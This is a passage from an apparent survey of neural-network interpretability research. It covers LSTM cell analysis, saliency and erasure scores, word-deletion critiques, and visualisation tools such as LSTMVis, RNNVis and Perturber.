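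Karpathy and colleagues describe the LSTM's advantage beyond 60 characters differently in two versions of the paper. In one, they write that it slowly decays. In the workshop version, they write that it stays roughly constant, which they take as a sign that the LSTM may have trouble with longer distances. Neither version describes a sudden drop at 100 characters, where the training signal ended.

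A quotation cell can hold its value for 230 characters, but the gains on braces stop growing at 60. Nesting may explain the difference. Quotations in a novel rarely contain other quotations, so one on-off value is enough to track them. Braces nest, and a cell that switches off at the first closing brace would be wrong about the outer block. Another possible explanation is that code contains local clues, such as a line with less indentation than the one before, which both models can use. The measurements don't separate these explanations.

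Karpathy and colleagues also compared the LSTM's predictions during training with those of the fixed-window networks. The LSTM's predictions were closest at first to those of a network that receives one character, then two, then three, then four. This is consistent with their idea that the quotation cell developed on short quotations first. However, they didn't follow any individual cell through training, and most quotations are much longer than four characters.

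### Sorting 140,000 errors

Next, they sorted the mistakes of their best *War and Peace* LSTM, counting an error whenever the network gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. This standard is strict, since a correct character given a probability of 0.45 could be the most probable one and still count as an error. By this measure, the network made 140,000 errors in 330,000 characters, or 42 percent.

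They then removed errors in stages. Each stage used what the paper calls an oracle, a rule that removes all errors of a certain kind to show how many there are.

| Oracle, in order of use | Share of errors removed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| An n-gram model with one to nine characters of context gets it right | 18% | 25,000 |
| The word occurred earlier in the recent text | 6% | 8,000 |
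| The word is rare in the training text | 9% | 13,000 |
| The character follows a space, quotation mark or newline | 37% | 52,000 |
| Punctuation and everything left over | 30% | 42,000 |

The order in which the oracles are applied affects the share of errors assigned to each, because many errors fit several descriptions and the first matching oracle removes them. The first oracle's test is also lenient, since it removes an error if any of nine models was right, although nobody could have known in advance which one to trust.

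Even so, 18 percent is a lot for errors that a model with at most nine characters of context could avoid. The 37 percent is mostly due to guessing the next word being harder than completing one that has already begun.

The second oracle came from a specific failure, in which the LSTM makes little use of a name in the recent text. In "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", a network that fails to predict the letters of the first "Mary" almost always fails on the second in nearly the same way. An LSTM can therefore track an open quotation over 230 characters, which takes one value, and still fail to reuse a name from a few words earlier, because that requires storing its spelling.

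The smallest LSTM, with 50,000 parameters, made 184,000 errors. The larger network avoided 44,000 of these, including 36,000 that the n-gram oracle removes. Making the network 26 times larger therefore mainly improved its short-range predictions. Karpathy and colleagues took this as some evidence that further progress might need new architectures instead of larger networks, although they were extrapolating from two networks and one novel.

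The result suggests that labelling individual cells may miss much of what the network learned. The labelled cells track long-range structure, but most of the larger network's gains were short-range. The units that looked random in the coloured text probably produced those gains, either individually or together.

### Does the network use its line-length cell?

The line-length cell provides the strongest link between the two halves of the study. It tracks the distance from the last newline, and the network predicts carriage returns much better than a model that can't measure this distance. Karpathy and colleagues say only that the cell "seems particularly well-tuned for this specific task". These findings don't establish that the network uses the cell to predict newlines.

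The comparison with the 20-gram model is good evidence that the network uses long-range information about its position in the line, but it doesn't show where in the network that information is. The coloured text shows that one cell carries it, but doesn't rule out that many others do too.

Later work on other LSTMs suggests that duplication is plausible. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) trained a network with 100 hidden units to recall an item from the middle of a sequence. Its full cell state predicted the position in the sequence almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), and at least two units behaved like counters.

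The colours also show the cell's memory before the output gate scales it for the rest of the network. The saturation plots show that no output gate was shut all the time, but not whether this cell's gate is open near the end of a line, when the count would matter most.

The best argument that the network uses the cell comes from how training works. Training changes weights only according to their effect on the predictions, so a clean counter is unlikely to appear and survive unless it helps the network predict. Karpathy argues similarly in the blog post that the quotation cell developed because it is useful for prediction.

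The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), some units in networks trained on strings of brackets counted the length of the input, which matching brackets doesn't require. A counter might also be useful for something other than newlines. The count alone can't determine where a line ends, since that depends on whether the next word fits in the space left. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that a much later language model makes this comparison.

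Changing the text would test part of the claim. If someone inserts a newline in the middle of a line, the cell should jump back to its high starting value, and the network should predict the next newline about 70 characters after the inserted one. But both changes would also occur if the cell played no part in the prediction and other units made it.

Changing the cell's value would be a more direct test. Halfway through a line, one could set its memory to the value it usually has after 70 characters, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the probability of a carriage return rises at the next space. A clear rise would show that the cell can influence the prediction in the expected direction. The absence of a rise would be weaker evidence that it cannot, since other cells that track line position could outweigh it. Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off any cells or change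 their values.

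## Deleting words, dimensions and units, 2015 to 2017

Karpathy and colleagues coloured texts without altering them. Other researchers, working with networks that read whole words, began to alter the input and to score how much each word or number mattered. A program could use these scores to rank every word in a collection or every unit in a layer, but a person still had to name the highly ranked units.

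### Sixty numbers per phrase

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained three networks to judge the sentiment of phrases from film reviews: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which also reads the sentence backwards. The networks classified sentences as positive or negative with 85.0, 87.0 and 87.8 percent accuracy, respectively.

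The hidden layers had 60 units, few enough to plot them all. Li and colleagues drew the representation of a phrase as a strip of 60 coloured bars, then compared strips for phrases that differed by a small addition, such as "a lot", "incredibly" or "not". Intensifiers strengthened a few of the values. Negation reversed some of them, although the researchers found this pattern less clear.

These comparisons are close to minimal pairs, and plotting every unit avoids having to choose which to show. But Li and colleagues still picked out the interesting bars by eye, from a handful of phrases. They concluded that certain dimensions mark negation in a "surprisingly localist" way, but didn't report whether the same bars reversed on other phrases.

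Another of their plots suggests that "negation" would be an incomplete label anyway. On a two-dimensional map of the representations, "not good" was among the negative words, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. A unit that simply reversed the sentiment of the next word wouldn't produce this.

Li and colleagues also followed the units word by word through two sentences of opposite sentiment, each with a second clause after "though". The difference between the two hidden states shrank when the network read the last words, "interesting" and "boring". They took this as a sign that the second clause competes with the first and partly cancels it. Forgetting could also contribute, since Hermans and Schrauwen had shown that differences in a hidden state fade with time. Giving both first clauses the same neutral ending would have separated the two explanations.

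### Saliency, and a sentence on which it fails

A plot of hidden units doesn't show which words the decision depends on. For this, Li and colleagues borrowed a measure from computer vision. Let $S_c$ be the score that the network gives to class $c$, such as "negative", and let $e$ be the vector of numbers that represents a word at the input. Near the actual input, a straight line approximates the score:

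$$S_c(e) \approx w^\top e + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

The saliency of each entry of the word vector is $|w|$, the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to that entry. It measures how fast the score would change if the entry changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the saliency of every entry of every word's vector.

On "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency at "hate". The contrast with the other words was weakest in the plain network and strongest in the bidirectional LSTM, where the other words had almost no saliency.

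The measure was misleading for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the plain network, nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause, but the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently classified the clause as positive. The first clause must therefore have determined the answer, even though its low saliency suggested that the network had not retained it.

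They suggested that a first derivative may be too rough for a strongly curved function. For example, suppose a network outputs $\sigma(10x)$, where $x$ is 1 if a certain clause is present and 0 if it isn't. With the clause present, the output is 0.99995 and its slope is only about 0.0005, so the saliency is close to zero even though removing the clause lowers the output to 0.5.

Saliency can also mislead when the function is linear. If a network adds up the word vectors and multiplies the sum by fixed weights, the derivative is the same for every word, so "hate" and "the" get equal saliency. Multiplying the derivative by each word's vector fixes this, because the product is exactly what that word adds to the score. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used this product as a fast substitute for deleting each word in turn, and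 reported that it selected the same words.

### The erasure score

Li and colleagues had exposed the problem by removing a clause. A year later, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used removal as their method in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They criticised the earlier measure for its "overly strong assumption" that the score is a linear combination of the inputs. They also criticised Karpathy and colleagues' approach for covering only a few cases that people had inspected by hand.

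Their score applies to anything one can erase, whether a word, an entry of a word vector or a hidden unit. For an example $e$ with correct label $c$, let $S(e,c)$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which is the loss on that example. Let $S(e,c,\neg d)$ be the loss after erasing $d$. The score is the relative increase, averaged over a set of examples $E$:

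$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg d) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}$$

If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.693, and the score is about 5.6. The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order and would give −5.6. The paper's reported scores follow the sign convention used here, since they are positive for words whose removal raises the loss and negative for words whose removal lowers it.

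Dividing by the original loss has a large effect. In each row below, the probability changes by 0.4.

| Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.010 | 0.528 | 51.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.511 | 1.609 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.303 | 0.693 | −0.7 |

A few examples on which the network was almost certain can therefore dominate an average. The score has no upper limit for harm, but it can't go below −1 for benefit, because the loss can't fall below zero.

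### Dimension 31

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky first applied the score to the entries of word vectors. They used two standard sets of 50-number vectors, GloVe and word2vec, as input to small networks for eight tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, recognising names and predicting how common a word is. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 units and was not recurrent.

With GloVe vectors, one entry, dimension 31, dominated almost every task. When it was removed and the networks were retrained, dimension 26 dominated instead. Importance spread across the other entries only after both were removed. The table shows four of the eight tasks.

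| Input | Part of speech (accuracy) | Names (accuracy) | Word shape (accuracy) | Word frequency (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 entries | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.256 | 0.349 |
| Without 31 | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.259 | 0.355 |
| Without 31 and 26 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.250 | 0.413 |

Removing both entries barely changed accuracy on the seven classification tasks, which improved slightly on six and fell slightly on word shape. But the error in predicting word frequency rose by 18 percent.

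This fits the researchers' label for the two dimensions. The sizes of dimensions 31 and 26 track how common a word is, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.55 and 0.27. When the researchers trained with dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, the two dimensions lost most of their influence except on the frequency task. Word2vec vectors have no such dimensions, presumably because word2vec skips many occurrences of common words in training.

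Erasing an entry from a trained network tests whether that network relies on it. To test whether the task requires the entry, the network has to be retrained without it. Erasing dimension 31 hurt the trained network badly, but a network retrained without it performed almost as well, because the other entries carried enough of the same information. A high erasure score therefore applies only to the set of weights tested.

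The score produced the ranking without any human judgement, but people chose the name "word frequency" after noticing a pattern across tasks and checking it with a plot. Having frequency as one of the eight tasks helped them. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also scored every hidden unit in these networks and found that importance was more evenly spread in the higher layers, but they did not name any of those units.

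### Words ranked by three networks

They then erased words from film reviews, using the same three types of recurrent network as the 2015 study. The networks chose the right one of five sentiment classes for 45.3 percent of sentences (plain), 50.1 percent (LSTM) and 52.6 percent (bidirectional LSTM). These were their highest-ranked words:

| Network | Top four words, with their scores |
|---|---|
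| Bidirectional LSTM | masterpiece (104), sweetest (47), dreadful (44), stillborn (21) |
| LSTM | masterpiece (32), dreadful (32), sweetest (14), pathetic (9.8) |
| Plain network | pathetic (8.3), dreadful (6.2), brilliant (5.6), ungainly (4.6) |

The researchers concluded that LSTMs focus better on words that carry sentiment, presumably because of their gates. The size of the scores is weak evidence for this, because a score of 104 could mean a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35. A network that is initially more confident will therefore get higher scores even if it relies on the same words. But confidence can't explain everything. In the plain network, "hated" scored 4.3 and "disaster" only 0.02, while both scored above 3 in the two LSTMs.

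The negative scores helped find mistakes. Erasing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" reduced the bidirectional LSTM's loss by 83 percent. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky read through a list of such cases and identified several causes of the mistakes, including irony, words that reverse their usual meaning ("the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer"), and concessions such as "flat, but with a revelatory performance".

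Their list also contains cases that these explanations don't cover. Erasing "captivating" from "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners" also helped, although the review is positive and the word has its usual meaning. The correct label was "positive" rather than "very positive", so the word probably pushed the network one class too high. The list of causes depended on what people noticed when they read the errors that a program had found and sorted.

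Erasing one word at a time misses words whose meaning is repeated elsewhere in the text. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "brilliant", deleting either may change little. The researchers therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's decision. Trying every combination is infeasible, so they trained a second network to choose which words to delete. Its reward was 1 divided by the number of deleted words if the decision changed and zero otherwise, with a penalty for scattered deletions.

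On hotel reviews, the method picked out phrases about the relevant aspect, such as the rooms or the service. For the bidirectional LSTM, it had to delete more words and sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. The LSTM's low accuracy may explain this, since it predicted the rating for rooms correctly only 29.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for a simple classifier based on single words.

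### The omission score

Both of these scores need a correct label or a chosen class. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a measure that needs neither. They ran a sentence through a network with and without one word and compared the hidden states at the end:

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\left(h_{\text{end}}(S),\; h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\right)$$

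Here $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without its $i$-th word, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The score is 0 if deleting the word doesn't change the direction. Like Hermans and Schrauwen's typo test, this test pools all the units, but it uses a deleted word instead of a wrong character.

The network they studied, Imaginet, comes from *Learning language through pictures* (2015). Its two pathways, both built from GRUs, share word vectors and read the same image captions. The textual pathway predicts the next word, while the visual pathway predicts a numerical description of the picture once the caption ends. Comparing the pathways shows how the task affects what a network keeps from the same sentence.

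One caption was "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open". In the visual pathway, "baby" and "bed" had the highest omission scores. Kádár and colleagues used the pathway's prediction to retrieve the closest photograph from a collection, which showed a baby on a bed with a laptop. When they removed the word "baby" from the caption, the retrieved photograph showed a man lying on a bed.

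Across the captions, the visual pathway's scores were high mainly for nouns, lower for adjectives, lower still for verbs, and low for most other words. The textual pathway's scores were more even and relatively higher for words such as "the" and "on".

They also tested how well simple facts about a word predict its score. In the textual pathway, the word's identity explained 36 percent of the variation, and adding its position in the sentence raised this to 70 percent. Words near the end had more effect, as expected of a network that predicts the next word and gradually loses older ones. In the visual pathway, identity explained 49 percent, and adding position raised this only to 51 percent.

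A word's score also depended on its grammatical role, which a list of important words would not have shown. Words such as "baby" and "zebra" scored high in the visual pathway as the subject of a caption, but low as the second item in a pair, as in "a cow and its baby".

### Sentences with words missing

Deleting "baby" from the caption leaves "a sits on a bed", which is ungrammatical. The network may respond to the broken grammar rather than to the missing word. The same problem arises when an "x" replaces a bracket in C code.

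Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, raised this objection against the erasure method. In one of their examples, a network gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank symbol lowered this to 0.890, although the comma says nothing about the film. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. They proposed averaging over likely replacements instead of leaving a gap:

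$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}} p(y \mid \tilde{x}, x_{-i}) \cdot p(\tilde{x} \mid x_{-i})$$

The language model BERT supplies the probability of each replacement word $\tilde{x}$ given the rest of the sentence $x_{-i}$. With this method, the average score of neutral words fell from 0.175 to 0.053.

Feng and colleagues had already shown that networks can be unreliable on text with words removed. They repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the answer stayed the same. A question-answering network still gave the correct answer when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The importance scores were also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one more deletion.

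Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection more precisely in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argued that, for one trained network, the deletion certainly caused the change in output. But people take the score to reflect what the network learned from its data, and on inputs unlike anything in training, the output also depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

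One proposal was to train networks partly on sentences with most of their words removed. This lowered their accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on reduced inputs. Because the method requires training a new network, it is little help in understanding an existing one.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, answered that deleting a single word does little damage. They measured how many points of accuracy BERT-based classifiers lost on three tasks:

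| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the words deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

They found no evidence that averaging over replacements gave better scores than plain deletion. They also found that averaging gives low scores to words BERT can easily predict from context, however much the classifier relies on them. In "hot air balloons", BERT can predict "hot" almost perfectly from the other words, so nearly all the weight falls on the original word and its score is close to zero. This may also explain part of Kim and colleagues' improvement on neutral words, since many of them are easy to predict. Natural replacements helped on tests that retrained the classifier when about half the words were missing.

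The objection is therefore fairly weak against single deletions and strong against long series of them, although the measurements come from BERT-based classifiers and recurrent networks could be more fragile. Kádár and colleagues' results offer a partial check. Deleting "the" leaves an odd sentence more often than deleting an adjective does, so if oddness drove the scores, "the" should score higher. In the visual pathway, however, adjectives score higher. In the textual pathway, the relatively high scores for "the" could reflect either grammar or oddness.

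Another option is to swap an input instead of deleting it. A caption generator can't run without an image, so *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (2018) replaced the correct image with a different one and measured how much the generator's internal state changed.

The problem remains open for large language models. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides words from the model's attention mechanism, which keeps the other words in their places, but the recurrent networks discussed here have no such mechanism. *ICE* (2026) found that whether a score is judged faithful to the model depends on how the words are removed, and warned that replacements may preserve some of the information the test is meant to remove. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that common tests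 may penalise methods unfairly when they remove different amounts of information. Researchers still use the basic deletion-based and derivative-based scores, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes both in its comparison.

### Twenty contexts per unit

These word scores don't measure what a single hidden unit responds to. To investigate this, Kádár and colleagues collected top-activating examples in a 2016 preprint. They ran every caption through the network and stored every unit's activation at every word. For each unit, they then printed the three-word or five-word contexts leading up to its 20 highest activations.

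A program can do all of this for any number of units. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) reconstructs Imaginet with 1,024 units in each pathway. The preprint's tables show contexts for about ten units from each pathway. The researchers selected these units as examples and interpreted them by reading the contexts. Sajjad and colleagues call this manual step cumbersome and rate the method's scalability as low.

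The contexts often suggest a label but don't establish that it is the right one. Kádár and colleagues described one visual unit as responding to home electronics, and its three-word contexts include "cables on it" and "camera parts and". But its top five-word contexts include "such as beads and cords" and "all hanging on wires like", which would fit the label "cords and wires" at least as well. Comparing the unit's responses to captions with a wireless phone and captions with a string of beads could have tested which label fits better.

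They also used grammatical roles to narrow the search. They trained a classifier to predict each word's role from the units' activations and the neighbouring words, then looked at the units with the largest weights. This method suggests a label before anyone reads a unit's contexts, but the label can only be a role listed in the annotation, and it may be too broad. After reading the contexts for a textual unit that helped to predict the objects of prepositions, they added that the objects had to do with the outdoors, but one of the four contexts they printed is "a table covered", which doesn't clearly concern the outdoors.

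The journal version replaced most of this reading with a statistic. Kádár and colleagues sorted each unit's activations into 20 equally filled bins and computed the mutual information between the bin $a$ and the context $c$, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other:

$$I(A; C) = \sum_{a, c} p(a, c) \log \frac{p(a, c)}{p(a)\, p(c)}$$

The contexts were either sequences of words or sequences of grammatical roles. Compared with the visual pathway's units, the textual pathway's units were more strongly associated with grammatical roles than with particular words. This conclusion is about all the units together and didn't require anyone to interpret them individually.

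The researchers used the same statistic to find the unit in each network most strongly linked to grammatical patterns, then went back to reading the top five contexts for each unit. They described all three units as capturing something similar, part of a construction with an animate subject or main noun, though less clearly in the visual pathway. But the top contexts for the unit in the separate language model, which they trained for comparison, include "cookie attached to", "purses sitting on" and "desserts sitting next". A person or animal may have appeared earlier in those captions, but the printed contexts don't include one.

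## Interactive tools for searching hidden states, from 2016

Coloured text shows how one unit behaves on one passage. If the pattern suggests a label, the next step is to look for other units that behave the same way and other passages that produce the same behaviour. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a browser-based tool for both searches.

An early prototype used a large grid of colours to show every cell at every word. The researchers abandoned it, partly because the grid became unreadable with many cells, and partly because neighbouring rows looked related even though the order of the cells is arbitrary. The released version draws each cell as a line that rises and falls along the text. The lines can show the hidden state, the memory or the gates, and the researchers found the memory easiest to work with.

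Several hundred lines on one plot are still hard to tell apart. In another prototype, analysts picked out lines by marking ranges of values on the plot, which was slow and drew attention away from the text. In LSTMVis, they select words instead.

### One session, step by step

Suppose an analyst suspects that a network tracks phrases such as "a little prince". She drags the mouse over these three words and sets a threshold $\ell$, say 0.3. The software selects every cell whose value is at least 0.3 at all three words:

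$$S_1 = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for every selected word } t\,\}$$

Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves fewer cells. The user can also require the cells to be below the threshold at the words just before and after the phrase, which removes cells that are always high.

The software then searches the whole dataset, typically more than a million words, for other passages during which the same cells are on. For each candidate passage it collects the set $S_2$ of cells that stay above the threshold throughout, and ranks the passages by how many cells $S_2$ shares with $S_1$. Ties go to the passage with fewer cells in the two sets combined, and length settles any that remain. Here is a made-up example in which the analyst's phrase selected cells 4, 9 and 17:

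| Passage | Cells on throughout | Shared | In either set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 9, 17 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4, 9, 17, 30, 52 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4, 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The 50 best matches appear as rows of text. The analyst can colour their words by any annotation she has loaded, such as parts of speech. She can keep the hypothesis "noun phrase" if the matches are noun phrases of various lengths with different first words, but if they all begin with "a", she has to revise it and select again.

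The search misses two kinds of evidence. A cell counts as on only when its value is high, so a cell that drops to −1 during noun phrases is never selected. The sign of a cell is arbitrary, since reversing it and adjusting the weights to match gives the same predictions. The display also shows only the best matches, so the analyst doesn't see the noun phrases during which the selected cells stay off, which would count against her label.

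### What LSTMVis turned up

The first case study used an artificial language of parentheses nested up to four deep, with digits that always match the current depth. The network had two layers of 300 units. Selecting "(4" picked out several cells, which were also active elsewhere at the fourth level, including in an empty pair of parentheses. That pair contains no 4, so the cells weren't simply responding to the digit. This is an easy case because predicting the digits requires tracking the depth.

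The second used a word-level LSTM with two layers and 650 hidden units, trained on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated corpus. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, and selecting "has invited" returned mostly verb phrases. Strobelt and colleagues stress that the tool can't confirm or reject a hypothesis, so they checked this one separately. They computed the set of active cells for every annotated noun and verb phrase of more than one word. When they projected these sets onto the directions in which they varied most, the two kinds of phrase largely separated.

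This is better than reading 50 matches, because it includes the phrases that the search would have left out. But noun phrases and verb phrases also contain different words, so an untrained network might separate them too. Hermans and Schrauwen used an untrained network as the control for their typo test. The phrases also came from sections of the corpus normally used for training, so they weren't fresh text.

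The check concerned sets of cells. The researchers report that single cells with a clear meaning were rare in text, apart from some for quotation marks, brackets and commas. That sounds more pessimistic than Karpathy's figure of 5 percent, although nobody published a count to support either statement.

By contrast, in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, certain cells switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when the progression varied in length. The paper shows one such cell for each of three progressions, but these are chosen examples, like the cells of Karpathy and colleagues.

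A biologist who came across the tool online used it to debug a network that reads DNA. Without needing to work out what any unit meant, he noticed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another contained artefacts from a badly aligned layer.

LSTMVis becomes hard to use with more than about 500 units. Strobelt and colleagues tried reducing the number of plotted lines automatically, but found the results harder to interpret without a direct link to the data. Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepBase* that people's interpretations of such plots are "simply guesses" that nobody could extend by hand to every unit.

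There is little evidence on how well other people do with LSTMVis. Its website had about 19,500 page views in the first 300 days, but only about 10 percent of users tried the demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. Other groups applied the tool to business processes and to vague language in privacy policies. The paper reports no test of whether analysts reach correct labels, or whether two analysts reach the same one.

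### The expected response to a word

An analyst using LSTMVis needs a phrase to start from. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to start from an overview of all the units. Their tool, RNNVis, computes a list of words for each unit in advance.

They define a network's response to a word as the change in the hidden state when the network reads it, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. This compares two steps of the same text, unlike the typo test, which compares two texts at the same step. The change depends on the preceding words as well, so they average it over every occurrence of the word. For unit $j$ and a word $w$ that occurs $n_w$ times, the estimate of the expected response is

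$$s_j(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} \left( h_{t,j} - h_{t-1,j} \right)$$

The unit's explanation is the list of words with the largest values of $|s_j(w)|$, and the analyst chooses how many to show.

The reason for using changes is that they add up. If the hidden state starts at zero, its final value is the sum of all the changes. A classifier that gives class $i$ the score $u_i^\top h_T$ therefore satisfies

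$$\exp(u_i^\top h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(u_i^\top (h_t - h_{t-1})\right)$$

so each word contributes one factor to the class's probability before normalisation. For LSTMs, Ming and colleagues use changes in the memory $c$ instead, because it holds the long-term information. The equation doesn't carry over to $c$, since the output gate and a tanh stand between the memory and the prediction.

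The measure would work well on the toy bracket cell described earlier. The cell's expected response is +1 to "[", −1 to "]" and 0 to everything else. These values identify the boundary characters, which the label "inside square brackets" leaves vague.

Ranking inputs by expected response would fail on the quotation cell from *War and Peace*. That cell rises at half of the straight quotation marks and falls at the other half, so its expected response to the mark is about zero and the mark wouldn't appear in its list. RNNVis also plots the spread of a unit's responses, which would show the two opposite groups, but someone relying on the ranking would have no reason to check that plot. The line-length cell would cause a different problem, because it falls a little at every character and so would have a small negative response to all of them, although no particular character causes the fall.

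### Grouping units and words together

A network with 600 units and thousands of words has millions of expected responses. RNNVis treats them as links of different strengths between units and words, and uses a standard method called spectral co-clustering to sort both into groups at once. Each group of words appears as a word cloud and each group of units as a block of small squares. The line between a word group $W$ and a unit group $H$ shows their average response:

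$$e(W, H) = \frac{1}{|W|\,|H|} \sum_{w \in W} \sum_{j \in H} s_j(w)$$

The analyst sets the number of groups. The display can handle up to 20 groups and about 2,000 units, several times the comfortable limit of LSTMVis.

This shows every unit on the screen, including those without a clear function. But each unit goes into exactly one group, so the overview shows only one of a polysemantic unit's roles. Units that respond to the same words in opposite directions also cancel in the average if they are in the same group. In their smallest LSTM, for example, Ming and colleagues found that cells 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

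That LSTM was one of five word-level networks they trained on the Penn Treebank, with 200 to 1,500 units in each of two layers. An expert, also a co-author, examined the 200 cells of its top layer in ten groups. One word cloud contained prepositions and another contained modal verbs such as "would" and "could". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns, which the expert said all specify the noun that follows. That may be right, but one can find a description like this for most groups of words after seeing them.

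They estimated these responses on the test set, which the network hadn't trained on. The expert then named the groups from the same responses, so testing the labels still required a second text.

### Finding a fault in the training data

A second expert, also a co-author, used RNNVis on a GRU with 50 units, trained to classify 20,000 restaurant reviews as positive or negative. When the words were split into two groups, they separated by sentiment, but "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display although both occur in the reviews. The expert suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well, and then found that the data contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, its test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 percent, and "worst" and "rude" appeared in the negative word cloud.

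In this case the display led to a suspicion about which words the network had learned, and the expert could check it somewhere else. But the suspicion didn't depend on the function of any particular unit.

Ming and colleagues then interviewed four more people, two machine learning researchers and two graduate students. After exploring both versions of the review network, all four guessed correctly which was more accurate. Four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16, so this is modest evidence that the display is informative. One interviewee at first mistook the groups of units for layers of the network. The interviews didn't test whether people could say what a unit does.

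### Changing the text means giving up the units

In both tools, the analyst mostly watches a trained network process text and doesn't change individual words to test a label. The next tools made such changes easy but no longer showed individual units.

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) built Seq2Seq-Vis, a tool for networks that translate or summarise text. They first tried line charts of the hidden units, as in LSTMVis, but the domain scientists they worked with rejected these as too noisy. The final version treats the whole hidden state as one point and looks up the 20 most similar states from 50,000 training sentences. Users can also replace a word and compare the new run with the original.

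In one comparison, a small network converts dates to a standard format, and the user enters two dates that differ only in the month, "March 21, 2000" and "May 21, 2000". The paths of the two states separate around the letters "r" and "c" and are similar before and after. At the "a" of "May", the most similar training states come about equally from "May" and "March", as one would expect if the state doesn't yet identify the month. The comparison doesn't require the user to choose a unit, but it also doesn't show which units encode the month.

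Words, like characters, can't be adjusted by small amounts, so Strobelt and colleagues' tool suggests replacements whose word vectors are close to the original word's. *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) also lets users change words and immediately see the effect on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It shows the network's predictions and its attention weights, which measure how strongly the network links each pair of words, but it doesn't show individual units.

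### Perturber: sliders for an image network

The clearest example of a tool for altering inputs and inspecting single units comes from image recognition. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes Perturber, whose input is a picture of a three-dimensional scene, such as a dog in front of a background. The user has more than 20 controls, including sliders that rotate the dog, fade its fur, gradually turn it into a cat or blur the background. The picture goes straight into Inception-V1, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image and isn't recurrent.

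Each neuron in this network has an activation at every position in the image. Perturber shows these activations as a coloured map that updates as the slider moves, next to a synthetic image of what activates the neuron most. Sietzen and colleagues chose activation maps over a method based on derivatives because the maps need only one forward pass, so they can update live.

In one example, they picked a neuron that responds strongly to left-facing dog faces, cut a picture of one into squares and shuffled them. The neuron still responded to squares with parts of the face, especially the strong contrasts around the mouth, but not to those with ears. "Left-facing dog face" would be too broad a label. Karpathy and colleagues' coloured text offered no similarly quick way to narrow a label.

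A three-dimensional scene also makes it easy to change one thing at a time. For example, rotating the dog leaves its fur and the background the same. Some changes are still odd. When the user removes the dog's texture, the standard network identifies a piggy bank, and its dog neurons become less active. This could be because the fur is missing or because smooth grey dogs are rare in photographs.

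### Neurons chosen in advance

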